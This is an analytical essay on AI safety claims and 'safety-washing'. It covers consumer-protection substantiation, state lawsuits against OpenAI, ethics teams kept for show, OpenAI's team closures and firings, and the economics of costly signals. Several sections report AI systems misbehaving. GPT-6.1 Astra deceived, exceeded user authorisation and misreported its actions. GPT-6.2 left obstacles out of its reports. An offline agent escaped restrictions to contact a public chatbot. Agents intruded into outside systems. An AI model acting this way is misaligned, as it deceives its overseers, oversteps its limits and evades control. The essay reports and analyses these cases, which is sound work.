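A factual claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. The evidence the company holds when it makes the claim is called substantiation, and without it an advertisement can be deceptive even if the claim later turns out to be true. Mondaq advises companies to keep records of testing and validation from the time they make a claim. The same standards apply to claims made to business customers, so they cover developers that sell models mainly to companies. The FTC has also charged suppliers over misleading marketing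 materials that other firms passed on to customers. A developer that gives resellers a slide calling its model "impossible to jailbreak" could therefore be liable for what the resellers tell their customers.

Regulators have completed cases over claims that resemble safety claims. The FTC acted against IntelliVision over claims of unbiased face recognition and against Evolv over claims about weapons detection. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about the error rates of its medical AI. Testing can support or undermine such claims. To call face recognition unbiased, a company needs error rates for different groups, since a good average can hide a bad result for one of them. The maker of a weapons scanner needs to know how many weapons the scanner misses and how often it stops people carrying harmless objects.

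A claim about a very low error rate needs a large test. Suppose a company says that its software makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical summaries, because doctors checked 100 summaries and found none. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100, ten times the claimed maximum, a sample of 100 would contain no serious mistakes about 37 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident in its claim, the company would have to define a serious mistake and find none in about 3,000 randomly chosen summaries.

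Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is usually lawful because reasonable people don't treat it as a statement of fact. OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" resembles puffery, although a critic could argue that it implies a comparison with rivals. The narrower claim that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to challenge because it compares two named models that both have test results.

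Context can make vague words more specific. "Safe" means little in a general slogan but more on a page that helps parents decide whether a child should use a product. A company also claims much less when it says it is working to make its models safe than when it says they are safe. According to Mondaq, statements about plans may carry different risks from statements about what a product does now, which need evidence that already exists.

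User surveys are often poor evidence for safety claims. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has objected to AI productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measured data. Similarly, a survey in which 90 percent of users say they feel safe with a chatbot shows that it reassures them, which could add to the risk if the chatbot is unsafe. The division cannot force companies to change their advertisements, but regulators can cite its published decisions.

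### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to News From The States, the 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's parental controls page that reads "Built with safety in mind", and Florida answers "Not so" in the first sentence of its reply.

The complaint attacks several kinds of statement:

| What OpenAI said or suggested | What Florida alleges |
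|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "Built with safety in mind" | The free version does not check users' ages, and the parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI put product launches and profit ahead of safety |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI gave GPT-4o a one-week evaluation when it needed months |

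The parental controls page may be Florida's best example, because parents read it when deciding what to allow. But "with safety in mind" could mean only that the designers thought about safety, and OpenAI can point to the controls as proof that they did. The statement about the company's mission is harder to challenge as a factual claim. Florida would have to persuade a court that consumers took it to describe how OpenAI makes decisions, and that this description was false.

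Florida's allegation about testing is more specific. It says that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward in 2024 to beat a Google release by a day, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. If true, this would be serious evidence about OpenAI's priorities. But a rushed test is not in itself a deceptive statement, and the complaint gives much more detail about the test than about what OpenAI told consumers about it. Florida also alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features it had not approved. Misleading a board could be very damaging evidence of character, but the alleged statement was not made to customers.

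Some of Florida's evidence of harm also concerns chatbots in general. The complaint cites a study of ChatGPT and other AI systems in which about 45 percent of answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. OpenAI's own admissions are more direct evidence about ChatGPT. It has said that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and its 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida uses that warning to show that OpenAI knew about the danger, but OpenAI could use it to show disclosure. However, few parents read technical reports, and Florida says the advertisements it objects to did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

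The complaint may not be an accurate record of what happened. Florida says it has personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these things but has not confirmed them first-hand. Much of its account of OpenAI's internal affairs comes from news articles and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. If the case proceeds, the court could require OpenAI to hand over test results and emails, which would show what the company knew when it made each claim.

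Only some of the ten counts depend on a misleading statement. Florida also alleges negligence, defective design, public nuisance and the unlawful collection of children's data. Another count alleges unfair practices. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A court could therefore find against OpenAI because ChatGPT was badly designed, without deciding that any statement about it was misleading.

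OpenAI disputes the case. In a statement reported by KMIT, it says its models repeatedly encouraged the suspects in the two shootings Florida cites to seek real-world support, and that it cooperated with the police. In Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, the company says it has "industry-leading protections and policies". This is another comparative safety claim, and supporting it would require a comparison with competitors' protections.

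The early arguments were about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because one count relies on federal rules about children's privacy (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). Altman has separately reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether any of OpenAI's statements were deceptive, and Florida has not proven its allegations.

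### When warnings become evidence

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would prohibit misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, among other things. The ban on misrepresentation fits a deception case well, but the restriction on development goes much further. An injunction under the Florida law would probably have no force outside the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

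Florida's motion relies heavily on warnings from OpenAI's own leaders. It quotes Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who defended RLHF and has since joined the company's board, as seeing "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Florida treats these statements as admissions that the company cannot make its technology safe.

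The warnings are weaker evidence that ChatGPT's advertising was deceptive. Christiano and Altman were talking about catastrophe, while the parental controls page concerns everyday harm to children. An executive could consistently believe that today's chatbot is suitable for teenagers and that a future model might escape human control. The warnings would contradict an advertisement only if its readers took "safe" to cover both kinds of harm.

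Using candid warnings in this way could also lead lawyers to advise executives to say less about danger in public. But if a company knows its product poses a serious danger to users and keeps advertising it without mentioning the danger, the omission can be legally deceptive.

### Nine more states

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI separately. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI* notes that each state sued in its own courts and that the attorneys general come from both major parties. The suits rest on different state laws, so the same statement could be unlawful in one state and permissible in another. Nebraska, for instance, also relies on a law about the design of online services for children.

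The central accusation resembles Florida's. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Idaho also blames the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court would struggle to judge how plausible that threat is, though it can compare a claim about medical advice with ChatGPT's answers.

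According to Mint (2026), the states are asking for civil penalties and orders to stop misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete children's data. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and self-improving models until more safeguards exist.

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Arab News says all the allegations may date from before then. Later improvements matter when a court decides whether an order against the company is still needed, but they do not excuse an earlier false claim. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

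Texas sued later in October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails. OpenAI replied that it had worked closely with experts to reduce risks, and called for industry-wide rules. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that in late 2025 the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and measurably reduced inappropriate responses in sensitive conversations. This evidence of real safety work would help OpenAI defend a claim that it had improved ChatGPT, but a claim that ChatGPT is safe also depends on how many inappropriate responses remain.

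None of these states has proven its case, and OpenAI says it will keep improving its safeguards.

### Claims that consumer law can hardly reach

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no law has an exemption for AI, so existing consumer protection law applies to chatbots. This is right, but those laws apply only to claims that count as commercial. Florida's statute covers advertising, offering and providing goods or services. A company's research group that labels an ordinary capability paper "alignment" may mislead other researchers without offering them anything. If the company's sales staff then cite the paper to persuade a hospital to buy the model, the label becomes part of a commercial claim.

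Securities law separately protects investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has treated exaggerated claims about the use of AI as securities fraud. A company that overstated its safety to investors could face a similar accusation. This risk becomes more relevant to OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

Sincere opinions are hard to challenge in any of these settings. An executive who says "I believe we are the most careful company" may be wrong without deceiving anyone. The statement becomes riskier if the executive does not believe it, or if it falsely implies a fact, such as that someone has compared the company with others.

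Claims about catastrophic risk are harder to assess because nobody can yet measure that risk. The substantiation rule helps a little, because a regulator can ask what evidence the company had without first working out the true risk. A company with no analysis would be in a weak position. But if a company produced a long and careful argument, experts might disagree about whether it was good enough, and a judge would be poorly placed to settle the disagreement.

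California has a more specific law, SB 53, which bars large frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It covers claims that might never influence a customer's purchase, such as an assurance about models a company uses only internally. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. If a developer said that it monitored all internal use of a model, its records could show that it did not, but a claim that a risk was "low" could not be disproved in the same way.

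States may lose some of this freedom to act. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states suing OpenAI were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

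## Safety and ethics teams as reputational assets

A company can signal that it takes safety seriously, without making any claim that a court could examine, by hiring respected researchers, giving their team an impressive name and letting them publish. Customers and legislators can see that the team exists, but not how often managers follow its advice. The researchers may be sincere, which makes the team more useful to the company's reputation because it gives outsiders a reason to trust them.

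### Decoupling

Decoupling is when an organisation under public pressure sets up the formal structures that outsiders expect, but keeps them for show and makes daily decisions much as before. For example, a school principal may introduce a policy to improve teaching but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in 1977, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to technology companies.

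Suppose a developer's rules require a safety team to review every model before release. If the company sells a model without the review, it has broken its own policy, and a leaked email could prove it. If the team reviews every model carefully but managers never change a launch date because of its findings, everyone has followed the policy, but the policy has achieved very little. Ali and colleagues expect this second problem to be common in AI ethics because results are hard to measure. It is also harder to expose, since the company can truthfully say that it reviewed every model.

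Neither form requires a plan to deceive anyone. A chief executive may set up a team in good faith and then reward the rest of the company for launching products quickly. To find out whether a team has power, outsiders can look at five levers:

| Lever | Sign of power | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | The team controls its own staff and computing power | It has to ask product teams for resources |
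| **Access to models** | It can test the most capable internal models early | It sees a nearly finished product shortly before launch |
| **Say over release** | It can delay a launch | It gives advice that product managers may ignore |
| **Freedom to publish** | It can report unwelcome results and talk to outside evaluators | Managers can block papers that embarrass the company |
| **Reporting line** | Its leader answers to the chief executive or the board | Its leader answers to whoever is responsible for the launch |

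### Interviews with ethics workers

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The lead author conducted every interview by video, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

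Most of the ethics workers found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but this changed when their advice threatened a launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Product managers controlled time and money, so ethics workers might have to persuade them to pay for a better dataset. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when it was hard to change.

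Companies also judged staff on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to produce comparable numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving its platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are especially damaging for ethics workers, who lack formal authority and depend on personal relationships to get anything done. Ethics workers also carry much of the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower, without protection, if a problem surfaced near a launch.

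A director in the sample had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced at the company, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

These numbers are too small to show how common the obstacles are. Frustrated people may have been more willing to talk, but many others declined because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample could also have missed some of the worst cases. The interviewees worked mostly on fairness and similar harms. Researchers who study catastrophic risk at a frontier developer may have either more or less influence than they did.

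Interviewees got products changed, especially when product teams consulted them early or when they presented a fairness problem as a quality problem, so the study does not support the view that ethics teams are only for show. A few described mandatory assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Such a rule gives ethics workers influence that doesn't depend on how persuasive they are or which managers they know.

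### Google's Ethical AI team

The best-known dispute over freedom to publish took place at Google. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company.

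The dispute shows that managers could overrule the team's leaders on a paper about a technology that mattered to Google's business, although companies can have good reasons to review research before publication, and Google argued that the paper ignored relevant work. Google had also scrapped its outside ethics council in 2019, so it faced little independent criticism that it could not stop. The case does not show that the team's other work was useless. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence of the risk people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field.

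### OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to the team was unusually specific, but it was smaller than it sounded. If a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20, the team gets 20 percent of the total, but once the company has 400 units, the same 20 are only 5 percent. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule, so it could provide very little in the first year and still claim to be on course.

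OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the technology news site TNW. He also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint suggests the promised resources were not reliably available, though it doesn't show how much the team received. Closing the team made the promise much harder to check, because outsiders could no longer ask about the team's current share.

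OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research. Less than ten days later, it announced a new safety committee and said it would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, Fortune (2024) reported. In the same post, it said it had begun training its next frontier model.

More closures and reorganisations followed:

| Team | End | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Superalignment** | May 2024 | Both leaders left and other members joined wider research |
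| **AGI Readiness** | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| **Mission Alignment** | February 2026 | Members took other roles and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| **Preparedness** | July 2026, disputed | Senior staff in existing teams took over its areas of risk |

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and confirmed that it had reassigned the members. The company had described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

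OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. In both accounts, different people now handled different risks, and the remaining dispute is whether they still formed a team.

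There are reasonable arguments for placing safety specialists in product teams. Managers can ignore a central team's warnings, and a biological risk specialist who works beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. But specialists who depend on a product team's goodwill may find it harder to object, and a risk that spans several subjects can be missed because no specialist is responsible for all of it. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability, so the company could still act on a dangerous result after adopting this arrangement.

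### The researchers fired in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been deeply worried by the decline in monitorability and was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, covers both sides at length.

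OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on that investigation. Its security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

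The researchers say they received different explanations, none of them in writing. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, was told that the problem was how he had done so. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that the problem was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

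Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* notes that a company that had punished critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. But an employer with good grounds for firing someone might also keep the details private. All three former employees had publicly voiced alarm while working there. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired people for any criticism at all, though it may have been less tolerant of close contact with outside investigators.

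Google also cited confidential material when it fired Mitchell. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Companies need confidentiality rules, but safety researchers who work with outsiders can easily break them, or appear to. It would help to know whether OpenAI treats other employees the same way when they use unapproved messaging apps or share too much with a business partner.

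The dismissals may weaken safety work even if they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. OpenAI says it encourages debate, and it has run a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research staff assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", but its employees may not discuss model architectures with them. That rules out the kind of design details at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation.

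### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that safety work can stop a product also comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. It also sometimes failed to report its actions accurately.

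Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. As Jain described the trade-off, a persistent agent is more useful but may also keep going when it should stop and ask permission. OpenAI withheld the model, although it could have advertised the persistence and described the risk as a known limitation.

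The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call it a publicity stunt, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. But he also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would make it a poor stunt.

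Some evidence suggests that the safety staff had real influence. OpenAI found the problems in its own tests, on a model that customers had never used. Jain, who publicly explained the decision, was the person OpenAI had named six weeks earlier when it denied disbanding Preparedness. In this case at least, a bad test result still stopped a launch under the new reporting line.

Outside events also made a release much riskier than it would have been in the spring. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into Australia's Medicare system. On the day the news broke, Florida asked a court to restrict the company's development of new models. Another incident, involving a model OpenAI knew was deceptive, would have badly hurt the company in court and in Congress.

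Both explanations can be true. The incidents probably made the safety staff's arguments more persuasive, and without their tests OpenAI would have had no result to act on. However, a team that can stop a launch only after a public scandal has much less power than one that can stop it beforehand. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know what the safety staff recommended before July and how managers responded. Florida alleges that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o in 2024, but it has not proven this.

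California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth and rapid development above safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the breach. If the case goes ahead, newly disclosed internal messages could show who asked for delays and who refused them.

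OpenAI's next release reflects less well on its standards. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work than GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the new model may still have been much better than the shelved one. But it does show that a decline in this kind of honesty was not enough by itself to stop a launch.

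### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

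The alert is evidence that OpenAI staff had built working monitoring, although a fast-moving agent could do a great deal in two and a half hours. OpenAI also lost research time to the pause. The pause came after months of scandal, so it is weaker evidence of the safety staff's ordinary influence than a similar decision a year earlier would have been.

Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, the same year it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Outsiders know that both companies stopped, but not whether safety staff ordered the pauses, executives made the decision themselves, or lawyers warned that continuing would be hard to defend.

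### Whether to join such a team

Some people who fear a catastrophe think safety researchers should refuse to work for frontier developers. They argue that the researchers' presence makes a dangerous company look responsible and placates people who would otherwise campaign for a moratorium. Others reply that the companies will build the models anyway, and would do so with fewer tests and weaker safeguards if they had no safety staff.

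The way companies use their safety research offers some evidence on the first argument. When critics attacked the October firings, OpenAI's research leaders pointed to the company's publications on monitorability (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The research was useful as a defence even though the fired researchers had campaigned for monitorability. But the defence may not have persuaded many people. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers. Stronger evidence would be a legislator dropping a bill, or an engineer taking a job, because a company had a respected safety team.

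The second argument depends on what the researchers change. The three researchers OpenAI fired had been central to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach and to efforts to get companies to agree on a monitorability standard. Someone also had to design and run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. These are real contributions, but a fair estimate of their effect must consider who else would have done the work.

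The harder a researcher is to replace, the more their decision to take or refuse a job affects a company's credibility and safety. If OpenAI could replace a researcher within a month with someone equally skilled and respected, the decision would have almost no effect on either. The two effects need not be equal. A famous professor with an advisory role may lend the company a great deal of credibility but change very little, while an unknown engineer who builds a good monitoring system improves safety but lends almost no credibility.

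Researchers can also lend their employer less credibility by criticising it in public. While at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, which no reader would have taken as an endorsement of the industry. Since the firings, employees may see public criticism as a greater risk to their jobs.

Some benefits of joining a frontier AI developer come only after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press, in an article that the Los Angeles Times republished, that the companies' talk of caution was "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will". He also advised Jacob Coxon before Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Their warnings carry more weight because both men had worked at a frontier developer. This is a weak reason to join for anyone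 who expects to stay for many years or to sign an agreement that prevents them from speaking.

### What closures and resignations prove

When a company closes a safety team, it shows that it was free to do so and that any promise attached to the team was poorly protected, but not that the work has stopped. Most of OpenAI's reorganisations moved people into other teams, where they may have continued the same research or worked on products. Outsiders can check whether those people still publish on safety and whether the company names someone responsible for it.

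A series of closures is stronger evidence than a single one. Any reorganisation can have a good explanation, but the interviews with ethics workers suggest that repeated reorganisations are harmful even when each makes sense, because people lose the contacts and knowledge they built up.

Resignations from safety teams also need to be compared with turnover across the company. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) listed eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI besides Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo said the departures had decimated the group. That is a serious loss for a small field, but people leave AI companies for many reasons. TNW cites twelve executives who left OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, several of them from business roles. If a quarter of all employees leave in a year, losing a quarter of the safety staff means little. Losing half would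 be more telling, but while those who left may know something that outsiders don't, competitors may also be offering them better jobs.

People who stay are also hard to interpret. They may be satisfied, afraid to speak, or unwilling to give up valuable shares. A departing employee's statements are usually more informative than the departure itself, especially if they can be checked. Leike's complaint about computing power was a factual claim that could be checked against OpenAI's records, whereas his remark about "shiny products" was a judgement about priorities that OpenAI could dispute indefinitely.

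## What makes cosmetic safety pay

A company gains from looking safe only if someone rewards it for that. Customers might buy its models, engineers might join it, investors might pay more for its shares, and grantmakers or legislators might treat it more favorably. The evidence for some of these rewards is thin, though critics often take them all for granted.

### Who rewards the appearance of safety

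Dario Amodei of Anthropic says business customers reward safety, though he was describing his own product. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that companies want models they can easily understand and control, so the firm's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI. Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the prospectus warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and business. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the warning deserves some weight. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, and Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share sales, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages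 of risks* that long risk sections are common.

Neither statement shows how many customers chose Anthropic for its caution. Customers clearly care about other things too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz links the company's slower sales growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

The closest thing to direct data comes from food. Vaintrob's post on safety-washing quotes a survey in which more than half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare or "natural" ingredients made them more inclined to buy. They were responding to the label, since they could not inspect the farm. But the survey measured intentions rather than purchases, and business customers, unlike these shoppers, can check some claims themselves, for example by testing a model for invented facts before paying for it. They can't test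 it for catastrophic risk, so if labels sway them at all, the effect is probably strongest for the claims that are hardest to check.

The only evidence that seeming careful helps a developer recruit is testimony, such as Mowshowitz's remark that people had relied on Anthropic's promises. The claim is plausible, but nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of recruits about why they chose one developer over another, or whether they accepted lower pay to work for the one that seemed more careful.

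Anthropic evidently expects investors to like, or at least tolerate, its mission. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's founders told prospective shareholders it was "a deeply values-driven organization". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus. However, investors who wanted to reward real safety work had little information for judging it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the filing called such work "resource-intensive" without giving a figure. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one sample week in July, but that figure covers only the one week and leaves out work that mainly needs people.

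What a company gains from regulators by appearing safe depends on the government. Europe's ethics guidelines for AI may have given companies more time before the law arrived. In Washington, President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" meant to help China, so a reputation for worrying about catastrophe can be a liability there. A company might still benefit if voluntary oversight replaced a stricter law. The *Los Angeles Times* column called the industry's preferred rules tantamount to self-regulation, but nobody has shown that the White House Accord stopped a bill that would otherwise have passed.

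### Rewards within research

Ren and colleagues name three causes of safety-washing. The first is safety by association, where readers count a paper as safety research because a famous safety researcher or team wrote it. They write that some of these papers are only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities work. The second is public relations. Companies report safety scores that rise with capability to appear responsible, especially when the public or regulators are pressuring them. The third is grant applications. Researchers whose advances are mainly in capabilities have a reason to describe them in terms of safety if that is what a grantmaker funds.

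These explanations are sensible, but Ren and colleagues offer no data for them. Their correlations show that companies and researchers *could* pass off capability gains as safety, but not how often they do so or why. It would be fairly easy to find out more. Researchers could give reviewers the same paper with and without its authors' names and ask whether it is safety research. They could also compare successful grant applications with the papers that followed and count how often the safety argument disappeared.

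### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Any developer can write "safety is our priority" on a web page, so readers learn almost nothing from it. A costly signal is an act that is much harder for those who lack the quality it is meant to show.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to a company. A blog post costs 1, so both careful and careless companies publish one. Letting outside investigators read all the internal test logs costs a careful company 2, mostly in staff time, but it costs a careless company 15 because the investigators will find things that drive customers away. Opening the logs would leave the careful company 8 ahead and the careless one 5 behind, so only the careful company does it, and outsiders can tell the two apart.

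An expensive safety gesture does not necessarily show that a company is careful. A television campaign might cost $50 million, but it would cost a careless company no more than a careful one. Delaying a model is a better signal because a company that believes the model is dangerous gets a smaller chance of disaster in return for the money it loses. Even then, a delay that looks expensive may have cost the company little if the model was not ready or a lawsuit had made the launch unattractive.

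### The price of exposure

Whether a careless company bothers to pretend depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose being believed is worth 10, a cosmetic safety programme costs 1, and exposure costs 30 in fines, lost customers and resignations. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the company's expected gain is:

gain = 10 − 1 − 30 × *p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 9/30, or 30 percent. Critics can make pretence unprofitable by raising the penalty, which lowers the threshold, or by improving audits, which raises the chance of exposure until it passes the threshold:

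| | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Threshold | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 20% | 30 | 30% | 3 |
| **Double the penalty** | 20% | 60 | 15% | −3 |
| **Double the chance of exposure** | 40% | 30 | 30% | −3 |

The calculation assumes that the company keeps the 10 even after exposure, which is realistic if it has already sold its shares or signed its contracts. If the company also loses the benefit when exposed, the threshold falls to 9/40, or 22.5 percent. A claim made just before a share sale or a legislative vote therefore deserves closer attention than the same claim made at another time.

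A company that can't profit from pretending may still not do real safety work. If real work earned the same 10 and cost 6, the company would gain 4, which is more than it would gain by pretending once the chance of exposure is above about 17 percent. If real work cost 12, the company would lose money on it however good the audits were. Exposure would then stop the false claims, but the company would do no safety work unless a law required it or the reward were much bigger.

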